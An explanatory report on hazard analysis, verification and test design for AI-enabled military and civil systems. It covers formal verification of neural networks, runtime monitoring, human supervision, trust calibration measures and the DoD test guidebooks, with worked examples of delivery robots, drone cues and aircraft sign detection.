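| Hazard and cause | The robot offers its package to a stranger because the recogniser has matched the wrong person |
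| How the measure works | A second network compares the person with photographs of the recipient, and the package stays locked unless it agrees |
| Assumed conditions | Daylight, a clean lens and recent photographs |
| Measured effect | In trials, it stopped 80 of 200 wrong matches and 490 of 9,800 correct ones |
| Its own failure modes | It accepts a lookalike, rejects the recipient, or takes so long that the recipient leaves before the second robot delivers |
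| Test that could show it ineffective | Testers present new lookalikes who have fooled the recogniser, and the claim fails if the checker accepts clearly more than 60 per cent |

The team should write the last entry before the test, because a bad result is tempting to explain away afterwards. The people who use the robots also need to know the assumed conditions. In their list of stakeholders, Nagy and Sivapragasam describe the user of an AI weapon as someone who assumes that it is safe and doesn't know that the safety analysis lacked rigour.

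### What formal verification can prove

A test shows what a network does with one input. Formal verification can cover every input in a stated region, a contrast drawn in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). The aim is to prove that

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds,

where f is the network, X is the region of inputs and ψ is the required property of the output. In practice, a program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in X that violates ψ. If it can show that there is none, it has proved the property.

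In a toy example, a network turns a sensor reading x between −1 and 1 into a steering command y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and engineers want to prove that y stays below 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding their ranges puts y between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the limit. The verifier then splits the range of x at zero. In each half, one term is zero, so y cannot exceed 1, which completes the proof. Many real verifiers also combine bounds with splits, but a large network may need an enormous number of splits.

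*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit for verifying neural networks at a few thousand neurons, which looks out of date. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest for verifiers whose benchmarks include VGG-16, an image network with more than 100 million weights. Verifiers may run out of time before settling some questions about such a network, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Small networks are much easier to verify. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), which concerns a space application, the verifier always reached an answer on networks with one layer of ten neurons.

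The choice of property to prove matters as much as the size of the network. Researchers have proved exact safety properties for a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, where the inputs are quantities and engineers can write the requirement as a formula. Nobody has such a formula for "this person is the recipient", and for images researchers most often study local robustness, the resistance to small pixel changes described earlier. Local robustness doesn't require the original label to be correct, so a network that labels a bus as a launcher could pass the test if it gave every slightly altered copy the same label.

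Some newer proofs cover more realistic changes. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers homographies, the distortions in the image of a flat surface when the camera's viewpoint changes, and applies its method to a runway classifier. The method is relevant to an aircraft approaching at a slightly different angle, but would not cover snow on the runway.

A proof also applies only to one set of weights. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that provable robustness varies greatly between models that differ in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. A programme that retrains its network therefore has to repeat the proof. *Bounding the Black Box* states that verification with solvers requires full access to the network's design and weights, so a buyer who wants independent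 proofs should secure that access in the contract.

Even a completed proof can fail to hold on some computers, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the fielded network rounds its numbers. A result very close to the permitted limit may change with the software or processor. The organisers of the 2026 contest had to fix the software version to make borderline results repeatable. A mitigation record that cites a proof should therefore list the weights, the verifier, and the software and hardware the network will run on.

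*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that formal verification can give strong guarantees for selected properties, but that researchers have not used it to show that a network follows the intended policy across its entire input space.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A programme can also monitor what the network receives in service and react when an input looks unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use a car that reads European traffic signs to show three ways a sign can be unfamiliar to the network. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operating envelope. A rare European sign is inside the envelope but appears in only a few training images. Another sign may be in the training data, but the network failed to learn it because of how its developers set up the training.

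A detector that measures how far an input lies from the training data might flag the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one. It would probably miss the badly learned sign, which resembles the training images. It would also miss a change in the correct answer for a familiar input, such as a fishing boat that has started to lay mines. The network can therefore be wrong without triggering an alarm, and an alarm doesn't establish that it is wrong, since a network can give the correct answer for an unusual picture.

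Detecting a problem reduces risk only if a safe response follows. Hodge and colleagues call for a plan that specifies the immediate action, how engineers will assess the effect of the alert and how they will correct the problem. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land. That response needs its own hazard analysis, because the drone may hit the tunnel wall on its way back or, in the worst case, start a fire.

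Monitors can also check a system's behaviour against written rules, such as a minimum distance between a robot and a worker. Farrell and colleagues report that such monitors detected faults that researchers had deliberately introduced into a robotic arm for removing space debris. Their work on the physical equipment also revealed gaps in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. A monitor's effect should therefore be measured on the real machine where possible, and with faults that the monitor's designers did not choose.

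### When a person is a real safeguard

Kroll and Berzins argue that research on supervisors gives little reason to assume that human supervision will remedy a machine's errors, though people often propose it. Complacency, loss of skill and mode confusion, all described earlier, can each defeat a supervisor. A guard watching a wall of camera feeds can cover more ground than one on patrol, but may come to assume that nothing is happening. Automation also leaves fewer people responsible for more of the system's behaviour, and the machine tends to hand control to them in unusual conditions.

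A system can meet a requirement to inform the crew of a mode change without preventing an accident, as the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows. After an airspeed sensor failed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight software stopped limiting how steeply the pilots could raise the nose. One pilot correctly read the mode change aloud and the other acknowledged it, but the pilot at the controls kept trying to climb out of a stall with the nose too high. The stall warning switched off at extreme angles and returned when the nose came down, so lowering the nose, which was the right action, appeared to cause the stall.

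Kroll and Berzins recommend combining a careful division of tasks between people and machines with timely feedback, training, and alarm thresholds that account for how false alarms affect the operator. They do not conclude that supervision is useless, and they reject both the view that a good interface can cure complacency and the view that dividing work between people and machines must fail. They also point out that nobody can correct a lethal action afterwards, so a system that can take one needs a higher level of confidence before it acts.

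For the package robots, this means the operator needs enough time and a safe default, such as keeping the package locked until the operator approves. A distracted operator then causes only a delay, whereas the same distraction could kill someone if the robot delivers unless the operator presses "stop". Operators should also make some deliveries by hand, so that they can still do it when the automation fails.

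The operator needs separate evidence as well. In the earlier example, operators comparing live video with a photograph rejected 95 of 100 wrong people. But if those 100 were ordinary stand-ins, the result has the same weakness as the checker's laboratory score, because the people who fool the network will look more like the recipient than the stand-ins did. Rain on the lens would also spoil the picture for both the network and the operator. A second camera or a spoken password would make their errors less likely to coincide, and trials with experienced operators could measure how much either one helps.

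A system is easier to supervise when a person can examine how it reached its output. Farrell and colleagues describe a prototype for hospital emergency departments that suggests diagnoses using rules specified by clinicians. The clinician who makes the final decision can inspect those rules. An operator cannot inspect a neural network's match in this way, and a display of "97 per cent" does not explain it.

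### From a risk target to a required miss rate

The programme manager sets a target risk for each hazard, which the mitigations should achieve. Engineers can work backwards from this target to the error rate a component can have. If fewer than one delivery in 1,000 may go to the wrong person and the checker misses 60 per cent of the recogniser's errors, the recogniser must be wrong in fewer than 0.001 / 0.60 = 0.17 per cent of deliveries. Its present error rate of 2 per cent is about 12 times too high.

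*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a more detailed case from civil aviation. A learned detector looks for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and the system warns the pilots if they approach one. The pilots should see the sign anyway, so the severity of a failed warning is only Minor and the safety target is one failure in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree divides this allowed failure rate among the parts of the system, giving the detector an allowed probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ of missing a sign during a taxi operation.

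The next step is to find out how many chances the detector has. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 metres while braking. The detector starts from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds. The design allows 12 images in that time and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the detector fails on seven or more. If each image has the same miss probability p and the errors are independent,

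P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin by requiring p to be at most 0.1, for which the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. A demanding target for the system thus becomes a modest one for the model, which has to find the sign in at least 90 per cent of images.

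The weakest assumption is that misses are independent, since successive pictures of the same sign are nearly alike. Pai acknowledges this but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirement, as long as engineers verify the detector on realistic, correlated data. That condition is essential because a detector can meet the requirement for single images while the system misses too many signs. Suppose that 1 per cent of signs are so faded that the detector misses them in every image, and that it misses 9.1 per cent of images of the other signs. Its overall miss rate is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.091 = 0.10, which meets the requirement for single images. But the system misses at least 1 per cent of signs, which is 50 times the target. Testers therefore have to count signs missed over whole approaches, as well as missed images.

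Pai also leaves out false detections, and says this makes the requirements too optimistic. For the package robots, a false match is the dangerous error, so a programme would have to extend the method before using it to set a target for their recogniser.

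## What does trust analysis examine and record?

A system can meet its required error rate and still contribute to a mishap, because its users may accept the errors that remain. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) reports that the operators had the time and the means to see that the tracks were not missiles and to stop the engagements. They did not do so because they had been trained to trust the system instead of questioning it.

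Before the war, testers had tried Patriot on tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that no test had included. The tests therefore gave little reason to rely on Patriot to recognise friendly aircraft in those conditions, but the crews relied on it anyway. Trust analysts study whether a system should be relied on for a stated purpose and whether its users rely on it too much or too little.

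### Two meanings of "trust"

Engineers usually use "trust" to mean the merits of the system. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) propose assessing trustworthiness objectively against standards, and deliberately leave out the user's trust. They sort the relevant qualities into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethics and "regulatability", which is how easily a regulator can verify and understand the system. Some of these qualities lack mature standards. For fairness, cooperation and adaptability, they propose that expert groups first agree on which qualities matter in each application.

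Human-factors specialists focus more on the user. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland laboratory, recommends testing the person and the machine as one system. It suggests that testers ask, among other things, whether operators underuse a tool or rely on it in ways they shouldn't. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes trust, the belief that one can depend on a system, from reliance, the use that follows from this belief. Testers can therefore judge calibration by comparing users' behaviour with the system's performance.

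The word "trust" in a name doesn't reliably show whether it means users' trust or a system's trustworthiness. The Pentagon's Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation evaluates the trustworthiness of systems, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness*, though its name suggests that it studies users. Nagy (2022), in *Two gaps that need to be filled in order to trust AI*, writes of software that earns commanders' trust by learning from wargames and operational tests. Better data could make the software's recommendations more accurate, but commanders might not notice the improvement, or might have trusted the software too much from the start.

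No single method is standard for either question, so a programme that reports a "trust assessment" should say which question it answered and how. Other methods include the Multisource AI Scorecard Table, a checklist based on the US intelligence community's standards for analysis. In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues investigated whether the checklist could distinguish more trustworthy systems from less trustworthy ones.

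### The MITRE checklists

In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) propose checklists that concern the system but score how a team developed it. They reason that testers who know how developers worked can plan better tests. MITRE prepared the checklists for the Pentagon's developmental test office.

One checklist has 14 items on derived requirements, the detailed requirements that a programme office writes by breaking down the top-level ones. Some items are about people, such as whether end users helped to write the requirements and will be able to report problems and correct the model. Others cover whether the requirements identify possible biases, favour interpretable designs, provide for logging, and specify when to retrain the model and how to replace it. Two cover what the system should do outside its safe operating bounds and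 what its hardware can withstand. The rest cover data sharing, cybersecurity, privacy, deployment and maintenance, and whether the team updates the requirements as the design changes.

The test lead fills in the checklist with the programme manager and subject specialists. They can repeat it during development so that the programme has time to correct weaknesses, but they should complete the last round before they write the test strategy. Each answer leads to a recommendation for the tests. Pomales and Charnetzki give two examples.

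| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Has the programme defined the hardware's limits? | Test up to those limits | Test the hardware until it fails |
| Can the programme replace the model, and has it written down how? | Have an AI specialist examine the procedures | Ask for a demonstration of retraining and redeployment during live testing, and note any risk to the mission |

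In both cases, a "no" makes the tests more demanding. This is the most practical part of the proposal, because it makes an honest "no" useful to the programme. But it also gives the programme manager, who helps to fill in the form and pays for the tests, a reason to prefer "yes", so the test lead should ask to see the document that supports each "yes".

The total score deserves less attention. Pomales and Charnetzki call it a quantitative metric but give no formula for combining the answers. None of the 14 items covers how often the model is wrong, so a team with thorough documentation could answer yes to all of them and still deliver a detector that misses half the launchers. The definition of trustworthiness they quote also fits the checklist poorly, because it concerns keeping information confidential, intact and available. In September 2025, they were still looking for partners to validate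 the recommendations in pilot projects. Until there are results from such projects, a high score is evidence of careful development but a weak predictor of how the system will perform.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means acting on a system's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right. Testers can measure both by watching what people do:

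over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance = correct recommendations rejected / all correct recommendations

Suppose the drone sends 1,000 cues about missile launchers in a trial. The vehicle is a launcher in 900 of them and something else, such as a bus, in the other 100. Two operators see the same cues and accept or reject each one.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
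|---|---|---|
| Correct cues accepted | 855 of 900 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Wrong cues accepted | 70 of 100 (70%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All cues accepted | 925 of 1,000 (92.5%) | 830 of 1,000 (83%) |
| Right decisions | 885 | 890 |

An operator's overall acceptance rate combines acceptance of correct cues with acceptance of wrong ones, and it mostly reflects the correct cues because they are nine times as common. A high rate, such as operator A's 92.5 per cent, shows that the operator uses the drone but not that the operator can tell correct cues from wrong ones. Comparing the rate with the drone's accuracy of 90 per cent, on the principle that reliance should match performance, doesn't show this either. Operator A is 2.5 points away from that figure and operator B is seven points away, but someone who accepted nine cues in ten at random, without looking at the pictures, would match it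 and accept about 90 of the 100 wrong cues.

The number of right decisions does not help much either, because the operators differ by only five and both are right less often than a person who accepts everything, who is right 900 times. The operators differ more in the kind of mistake they make. Operator A rejects 45 launchers and accepts 70 other vehicles, while operator B rejects 90 launchers and accepts 20 other vehicles. If accepting a wrong cue does k times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the total harm is 45 + 70k for operator A and 90 + 20k for operator B. Operator B does less harm whenever k is more than 0.9. k might be 10, for example, because accepting a bus may kill its passengers, while other sensors may still find a rejected launcher. The total harm would then be 745 for operator A, 290 for operator B and 1,000 for a person who accepts everything.

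The value of k is a judgement about severity, so the safety team should help set it. For a helicopter with no other warning of launchers, k might be close to one, and the two operators would be about equally good.

Counting acceptances can overstate the influence of the drone's label, because an operator who accepts a cue may have recognised the launcher unaided. Testers can check this by having operators judge some of the pictures before they see the label, then counting how often they change their judgement after seeing it.

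Accurate systems also produce few errors to study. If 99 per cent of the cues were correct, a trial of 1,000 would contain only ten wrong ones. An operator who accepted two of those ten would have a measured over-reliance rate of 20 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 51 per cent. If the operator accepted 20 of 100 wrong cues, the range would be 13 to 29 per cent. Testers can insert extra wrong cues, but operators who often see errors may become more watchful than they would be in service, which would make the measured rate too low.

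The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to assess training with representative users rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. It also recommends measuring trust across operating conditions and comparing it with the system's performance in each. If the system performs worse in haze, an operator who accepts 90 per cent of its cues in both conditions may be well calibrated in clear air but dangerously over-reliant in haze.

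### What questionnaires can add

Behaviour gives few clues to why people acted as they did, so testers also use questionnaires. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 published questionnaires for trust in automation, robots and computers, and find that their quality varies widely. A single-factor questionnaire measures whether a person trusts the system, while a multi-factor one also measures the kind of trust, such as whether the person believes that the system is competent, will keep to the rules, or serves the same goal as its user. Short questionnaires suit repeated use during a task. Long ones give more data but can only be given after the task, and tired people answer them carelessly.

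A trust rating cannot by itself reveal over-reliance. If an operator rates their trust in the drone at six out of seven, an analyst still doesn't know whether six is too high. Analysts need answers they can compare with something testers can measure. The guidebook suggests testing how well users know the system's limits and can predict its behaviour. For example, analysts can ask operators how many cues in 100 they expect to be correct in haze. If they answer 95 but testers found that only 70 were correct, they overestimate the drone by 25 points, and the programme can address this in their training.

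People may also rely on a system that they say they distrust. Razin and Alexander cite experiments with simulated emergencies in which people followed robots out of a building after seeing the robots make potentially fatal mistakes. In some, people under stress followed a robot even when they did not trust it or think it competent. Overloaded operators may likewise accept a recommendation because they lack time to check it. Razin and Alexander therefore recommend combining questionnaires with measures of behaviour and bodily responses.

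Explanations are a common remedy for badly calibrated trust, but the evidence that they work is mixed. Razin and Alexander report that users often do not examine an explanation critically and that just the appearance of transparency can reassure them. Explanations can also add to users' workload or make them trust a system less than its performance warrants. So a programme that adds explanations to its display has to measure again whether operators accept fewer wrong recommendations.

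Edwards Air Force Base describes flights with an AI assistant for pilots in which the measures included workload, decision-making and the ability to diagnose confusing system failures. A student on the test team said the flights helped him understand which information pilots trusted and what they asked next under pressure. Those follow-up questions are useful evidence because they help distinguish a pilot who asks the assistant for its source from one who simply acts on the answer.

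### Rating a pilot's interventions

Acceptance rates suit systems that make separate recommendations, but an automatic flight system acts continuously, and its pilot shows distrust by taking over. For such cases, Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) published a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale devised by a former military test pilot. An intervention is an action that interrupts or overrides the automation, or performs a task it has omitted, to deal with a threat and keep a margin of safety.

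The scale is modelled on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots have used for decades to rate how an aircraft handles. The evaluator answers yes-or-no questions about whether the pilot intervened, whether the flight could continue under normal procedures, and whether the safety of the aircraft or of people was at stake. The answers lead to one of three levels, each corresponding to the consequence the pilot avoided. Within a level, the rating is higher if the pilot had to adapt or invent a procedure instead of following one from the manual.

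| Level | Condition | Rating with an existing procedure | Rating with an improvised procedure | Consequence avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 1 | 2 | Inconvenience only |
| 2 | Abnormal | 3 | 4 | Minor damage or minor injury |
| 3 | Emergency | 5 | 6 | Major aircraft damage, serious injury or death |

This makes it easy to connect an intervention to the hazard log. If a pilot takes over at level 3, testers know that the automation can contribute to a severe mishap and where to look for mitigations or run more tests. The ratings are ranks, so a 6 is not twice as bad as a 3, and an average over many flights would mean little. A count for each level is more informative.

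Joslin's later talk to flight testers, *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, explains how to score real events. Any intervention during take-off, departure, approach or landing is scored at the top level, level 3, as is one that prevents a collision or recovers from an unusual attitude. One pilot took over because the guidance would have missed the runway, and the intervention was rated 5. Another corrected an aircraft flying at 270 knots at 7,000 feet, where the US limit is 250. The speed broke a rule but endangered no one, and the intervention was rated 1. Scoring by phase of flight is simple, but it puts a small correction near the ground at the same level as a narrow escape. A test programme with many landings will collect more level 3 ratings for that reason alone.

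Joslin could not get flight-test reports, which are often proprietary, and instead tried the scale on voluntary reports to a US aviation safety database. A search for words such as "automation" and "intervention" returned 139 reports, some of which turned out to be irrelevant. The relevant ones received ratings from 1 to 5, with roughly as many emergencies as normal conditions. Nobody had verified the reports, and none of them was about AI. The exercise shows that the scale can sort written accounts of trouble with automation. It is not yet known whether several test pilots would give the same event the same rating, which matters because each rating depends on what would have happened if the pilot had done nothing.

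Interventions can also be mistaken. Defense Acquisition Magazine says that evaluators must check whether each one preserved or reduced the margin of safety. A pilot who takes over from a system that was about to land correctly is under-relying on it, and may cause an accident that the system would have avoided.

A more serious gap is that the scale applies only when a pilot intervenes, so it gives no rating to a pilot who should have taken over and did not. The Patriot operators never intervened, so a scale of this kind would not have recorded their decisions. A programme that uses the scale should also review flights without interventions for moments when the automation was wrong and the pilot let it continue.

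### Is trust a sensible thing to test?

Razin and Alexander acknowledge that some people doubt whether trust is measurable or worth measuring. A strong version of that doubt is that trust describes the user, so a contractor can raise it without improving the system. A friendlier voice, a tidier display or a confident "97 per cent" on the screen might be enough. If a programme set a target for trust, it would be paying the contractor to persuade users.

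Much of the evidence that Razin and Alexander present supports this. They describe technology companies that use research on trust to hold their users' attention, and point out that vendors in general have an interest in maximising trust. Their main example is Tesla, which in early 2022 was the company the public trusted most to develop safe self-driving cars, and whose cars accounted for 91 per cent of crashes related to self-driving. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it also depends on how many such cars each company had on the road and how it recorded crashes. The incentive still exists, though, including in defence. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* links trust and trustworthiness to gaining "end-user buy-in", which a programme could win for a poor system.

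Testers should measure calibration, not the amount of trust. Suppose training made operator A perform like operator B. Acceptance would fall from 92.5 to 83 per cent, and a questionnaire might well show less trust. By the calibration measures, the training would be a success, because the operator would accept 50 fewer wrong cues while rejecting 45 more correct ones. A nicer display could produce that result only if it helped the operator to tell a bus from a launcher. Razin and Alexander note that honest information about a system that performs badly should reduce trust in it.

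Too little trust also causes problems. Nagy argues that a commander who does not trust a machine's recommendation is unlikely to commit large forces based on it, and recalls that people had predicted the attack on Pearl Harbor and were not believed. Hindsight makes this case look easier than it was, since commanders also receive many warnings that turn out to be wrong. They need a way to tell good warnings from bad ones, which is again a matter of calibration.

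The objection is therefore a good reason not to use trust as a pass mark, but it is not a reason against measuring reliance. Good calibration also does not show that a system is useful, because users who correctly ignore a useless detector are perfectly calibrated. A programme needs a separate finding on whether users should rely on the system at all.

### What the record should hold

The results belong in a trust record that the programme keeps with the hazard log. Developers can supply part of it. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends model cards, which describe the type of model, its intended uses and its known shortcomings. It also recommends data cards, which state where the data came from, when and why they were collected, what the labels mean, and how developers processed the data or added synthetic examples. The testers have to add the findings about users. This invented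 example of a trust record is for the drone's cues.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Draw the operator's attention to possible launchers ahead of a helicopter. The operator must confirm each one before ordering fire |
| Known limits | In haze, only 70 per cent of cues are correct. Nobody has tested the detector in snow. The position shows where the vehicle was when the drone took the picture |
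| Data origin | Photographs from two summer exercises in wooded country, labelled by image analysts, with synthetic pictures of desert |
| Evidence | In flight trials of this version of the model, 900 of 1,000 cues were correct. The development checklist has two "no" answers, and the entry lists the tests that followed from them |
| User findings | After training, operators accepted 90 per cent of correct cues and 20 per cent of wrong ones. They overestimated accuracy in haze by 25 points |
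| Conditions for withdrawing reliance | More than 17 cues in a batch of 100 prove wrong when checked against another source, the lens is damaged, or someone has changed the model |

The entry on data can help a commander avoid sending a system somewhere it will not work. *Augmenting Intelligence* (Smith, 2025) reports a small experiment in which a vision system trained to find tanks in lush green country was no use for finding them in a desert. A commander who reads that the desert pictures used to train the drone were synthetic has a reason to ask for a trial before sending it to a desert.

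Smith's guidance is for planning and forecasting tools and explicitly excludes weapons and robotics, but some of its questions suit any trust record. These include what safety controls stop the system from causing damage, how to test those controls, whether the development team can understand and audit the output, and whether an expert could retrain the model for a new need. Smith also recommends giving users the system after only a short introduction and seeing whether they can tell if it is working properly. For the drone, testers could damage the lens without warning the operators and record how long they take to notice.

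The last entry in the table is the easiest to leave vague. An operator can't act on "Stop using the system if performance is unsatisfactory." The guidebook calls for performance thresholds that trigger intervention after fielding, and department policy requires that users be able to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. A threshold is usable if it is a number, such as more than 17 wrong cues in a batch of 100. If one cue in ten is still wrong, as in the trials, only about 1% of batches would exceed that threshold by chance. If the error rate had doubled, nearly three-quarters of batches would exceed it. The record should also name who decides to stop and what the crew will use instead, because operators with no alternative are likely to go on using the cues.

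Not everyone needs the whole record. Razin and Alexander observe that an operator has to know what a system is for and when to expect it to work, while a developmental tester needs to see more of the algorithm. The drone's operator might carry one page with the intended use, the limits and the conditions for stopping. That page should include the finding that crews overestimate the drone in haze, since the crews are the ones who can correct this error.

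## How do hazards and trust questions become test tasks?

Testers have to find out whether the claims in hazard logs and trust records are true. For example, a hazard log might include the claim that a robot's lock almost never opens for the wrong person, and a trust record might include the claim that operators reject most wrong cues. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) list four things a tester must identify for any system: its intended tasks, measurable outcomes of those tasks, the conditions likely to affect the outcomes, and test points that allow conclusions about performance across those conditions. They argue that AI does not change these steps but makes the standard ways of carrying them out less effective. A safety test also needs a pass threshold and enough trials to show that the system meets it.

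### From log entry to test

The table converts a loss scenario, a mitigation claim and a trust question into tests. All the thresholds are invented.

| | Loss scenario | Mitigation claim | Trust question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The operator orders fire at a crossroads that the launcher has left. A new display now shows the age of the picture | The robot's lock opens wrongly less than once in 1,000 attempts | Do operators accept too many of the drone's wrong cues in haze? |
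| Objective | Find out whether operators with the new display still order fire on old positions | Find out how often the lock opens without the recipient's radio tag | Measure over-reliance in haze |
| Condition | A stand-in launcher drives away while testers block the radio for 50 seconds | No tag, a stranger's tag, a damaged tag, radio interference | Ordinary trained operators with a normal workload |
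| Measure | Share of trials with a (simulated) order to fire at the old position | Share of attempts in which the lock opens | Share of wrong cues that operators accept |
| Threshold, with 95 per cent confidence | Below 5 per cent | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 30 per cent |
| Sample needed to pass | 59 trials with no such order, or 93 with at most one | 2,995 attempts with no wrong opening | 100 wrong cues, of which operators accept at most 22 |

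"With 95 per cent confidence" means that a system exactly at the threshold would pass no more than one time in 20.

The 50-second radio block comes from the STPA scenario. A tester working only from the specification would have checked that cues arrive within 60 seconds, and the system would have passed. In the third test, operators must judge about 333 cues to see 100 wrong ones, because only 30 per cent of cues in haze are wrong.

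Thresholds should be calculated backward from the target risk for the hazard, as described earlier for airport signs. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing warns that a threshold written as a comparison, such as "detects targets as well as humans", is ambiguous. It could mean the best human or the average one, and it could refer to average performance or to the frequency of bad mistakes.

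The sample sizes also assume independent trials. Decisions by the same operator tend to resemble each other, so if each operator judges m wrong cues and the correlation between one person's decisions is ρ, then n decisions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, five operators who judge 20 wrong cues each provide the equivalent of 34 independent decisions. Fifty operators who judge two each provide the equivalent of 91. It is therefore better to recruit more operators than to show each of them more cues, though operators are usually the scarcer resource.

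### The four steps of the developmental guidebook

Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The February 2025 guidebook for AI-enabled systems arranges its advice in four steps, each with a list of questions. The table gives a selection.

| Step | What testers examine | Questions about hazards and trust |
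|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | Coverage of the operating conditions, labels, synthetic examples, signs of poisoning | Do the synthetic data represent the conditions of use? |
| 2. Model | Accuracy, robustness, sensitivity to small changes | Have developers identified potentially hazardous states of the model, so that testers can evaluate them later in the system? |
| 3. Integrated system | Performance with real hardware, users and connected systems | Can runtime monitoring prevent undesired behaviour? Do operators get enough information to understand and trust the system? |
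| 4. Fielded system | Changes in the data and in performance | Do measures exist for deciding when to retrain? |

For the package robots, a hazardous state in step 2 might be a confident match with someone who is not the recipient. Testers of the model can find which faces or clothes produce such a match. In step 3, they present people with similar faces or clothes to the complete robot and check whether the operator and the lock prevent the handover. The question in step 2 thus lets safety analysts pass their findings to the people who test the system.

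Test data have to differ from the training data, but not too much. A good score on nearly identical data is little evidence of how the system will perform in the conditions it will meet, and testers may learn little from a failure on data that have almost nothing in common with the training data. Researchers are still studying how to measure this difference, and the Department of Defense guidebook relies on expert judgement to decide whether the data match the intended operating environment.

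A model can also score well because its developers are optimising for the wrong measure. In one hypothetical case, a contractor's reward depends on how many chemical attacks a detector catches. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms may make the detector unusable. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise cautions that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance. The hazard log helps because it records which of the two errors can kill someone and how.

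Average and worst-case performance usually need separate tests. Testers of conventional equipment often use design of experiments, a family of statistical methods for choosing a few informative test points and estimating performance between them. This works if performance changes smoothly. Where it changes abruptly, as with an aircraft near the speed of sound, testers can use physics to predict where to test more closely. Most learned components have no comparable theory, and their failures may lie anywhere between the test points. The guidebook concludes that design of experiments tends to overestimate how predictable such systems are.

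Safeguards also need testing. In a runtime assurance design, a decision module switches from the learned component to a simpler backup when it classifies the learned component as undependable. Testers must establish that the module detects when the component is undependable, that it switches in time, and that the backup works in the conditions that trigger the switch. It is easy to test the backup in the wrong conditions. If the robots' backup is a human driver with a video screen, the driver will take over mainly in fog or rain, so a trial in sunshine would be nearly worthless. Testers should also check whether the driver responds quickly enough after hours of boredom.

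For users, the guidebook also recommends tests under unusually high workload, and free play, in which people and machines interact without a script so that unexpected behaviour can appear. Test teams should record why people and machines acted as they did, because a good outcome may be luck. If an operator held fire on the empty crossroads because of a distraction, the result would count as a success in the table above but would not be evidence that the new display works.

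Some of this evidence is needed before operational testing begins. Service members may take part only after a safety evaluator has issued a safety release, which draws on developmental results and the assurance case. Under the guidebook, safety authorities are expected to ask whether operators can promptly stop unintended behaviour, so it makes sense to measure early the time from the start of the behaviour to a complete stop.

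The guidebook's first release leaves a fuller account of the tester's role in safety engineering to later releases and refers readers to MIL-STD-882E for policy and practice. Each programme therefore has to work out for itself which hazard log entries lead to which tests. The Department of Defense (2025) also has a companion guidebook for autonomous systems, whose policy chapter covers the directive on autonomous weapons.

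### What the operational-test manual adds

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets rules for operational and live-fire testing. Its most useful addition is an independent test set that only the testers hold and developers never see. The manual separates this set from training data, validation data for tuning the model, and test data that developers and testers share. The independent set must have no examples in common with the others, represent operational conditions, allow for erroneous inputs, include new kinds of example, and grow over time. The programme manager appoints a trusted agent to help build and maintain the test data.

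Withholding test data protects against developers who tune a model, perhaps unintentionally, until it suits the test. This protection weakens as testers reuse the data and share results. If they tell the developers which 50 withheld images the recogniser got wrong and the developers retrain on similar ones, a better score on the same images no longer shows how the recogniser handles unseen people. The testers then need fresh images, which is a good reason for requiring the test set to grow.

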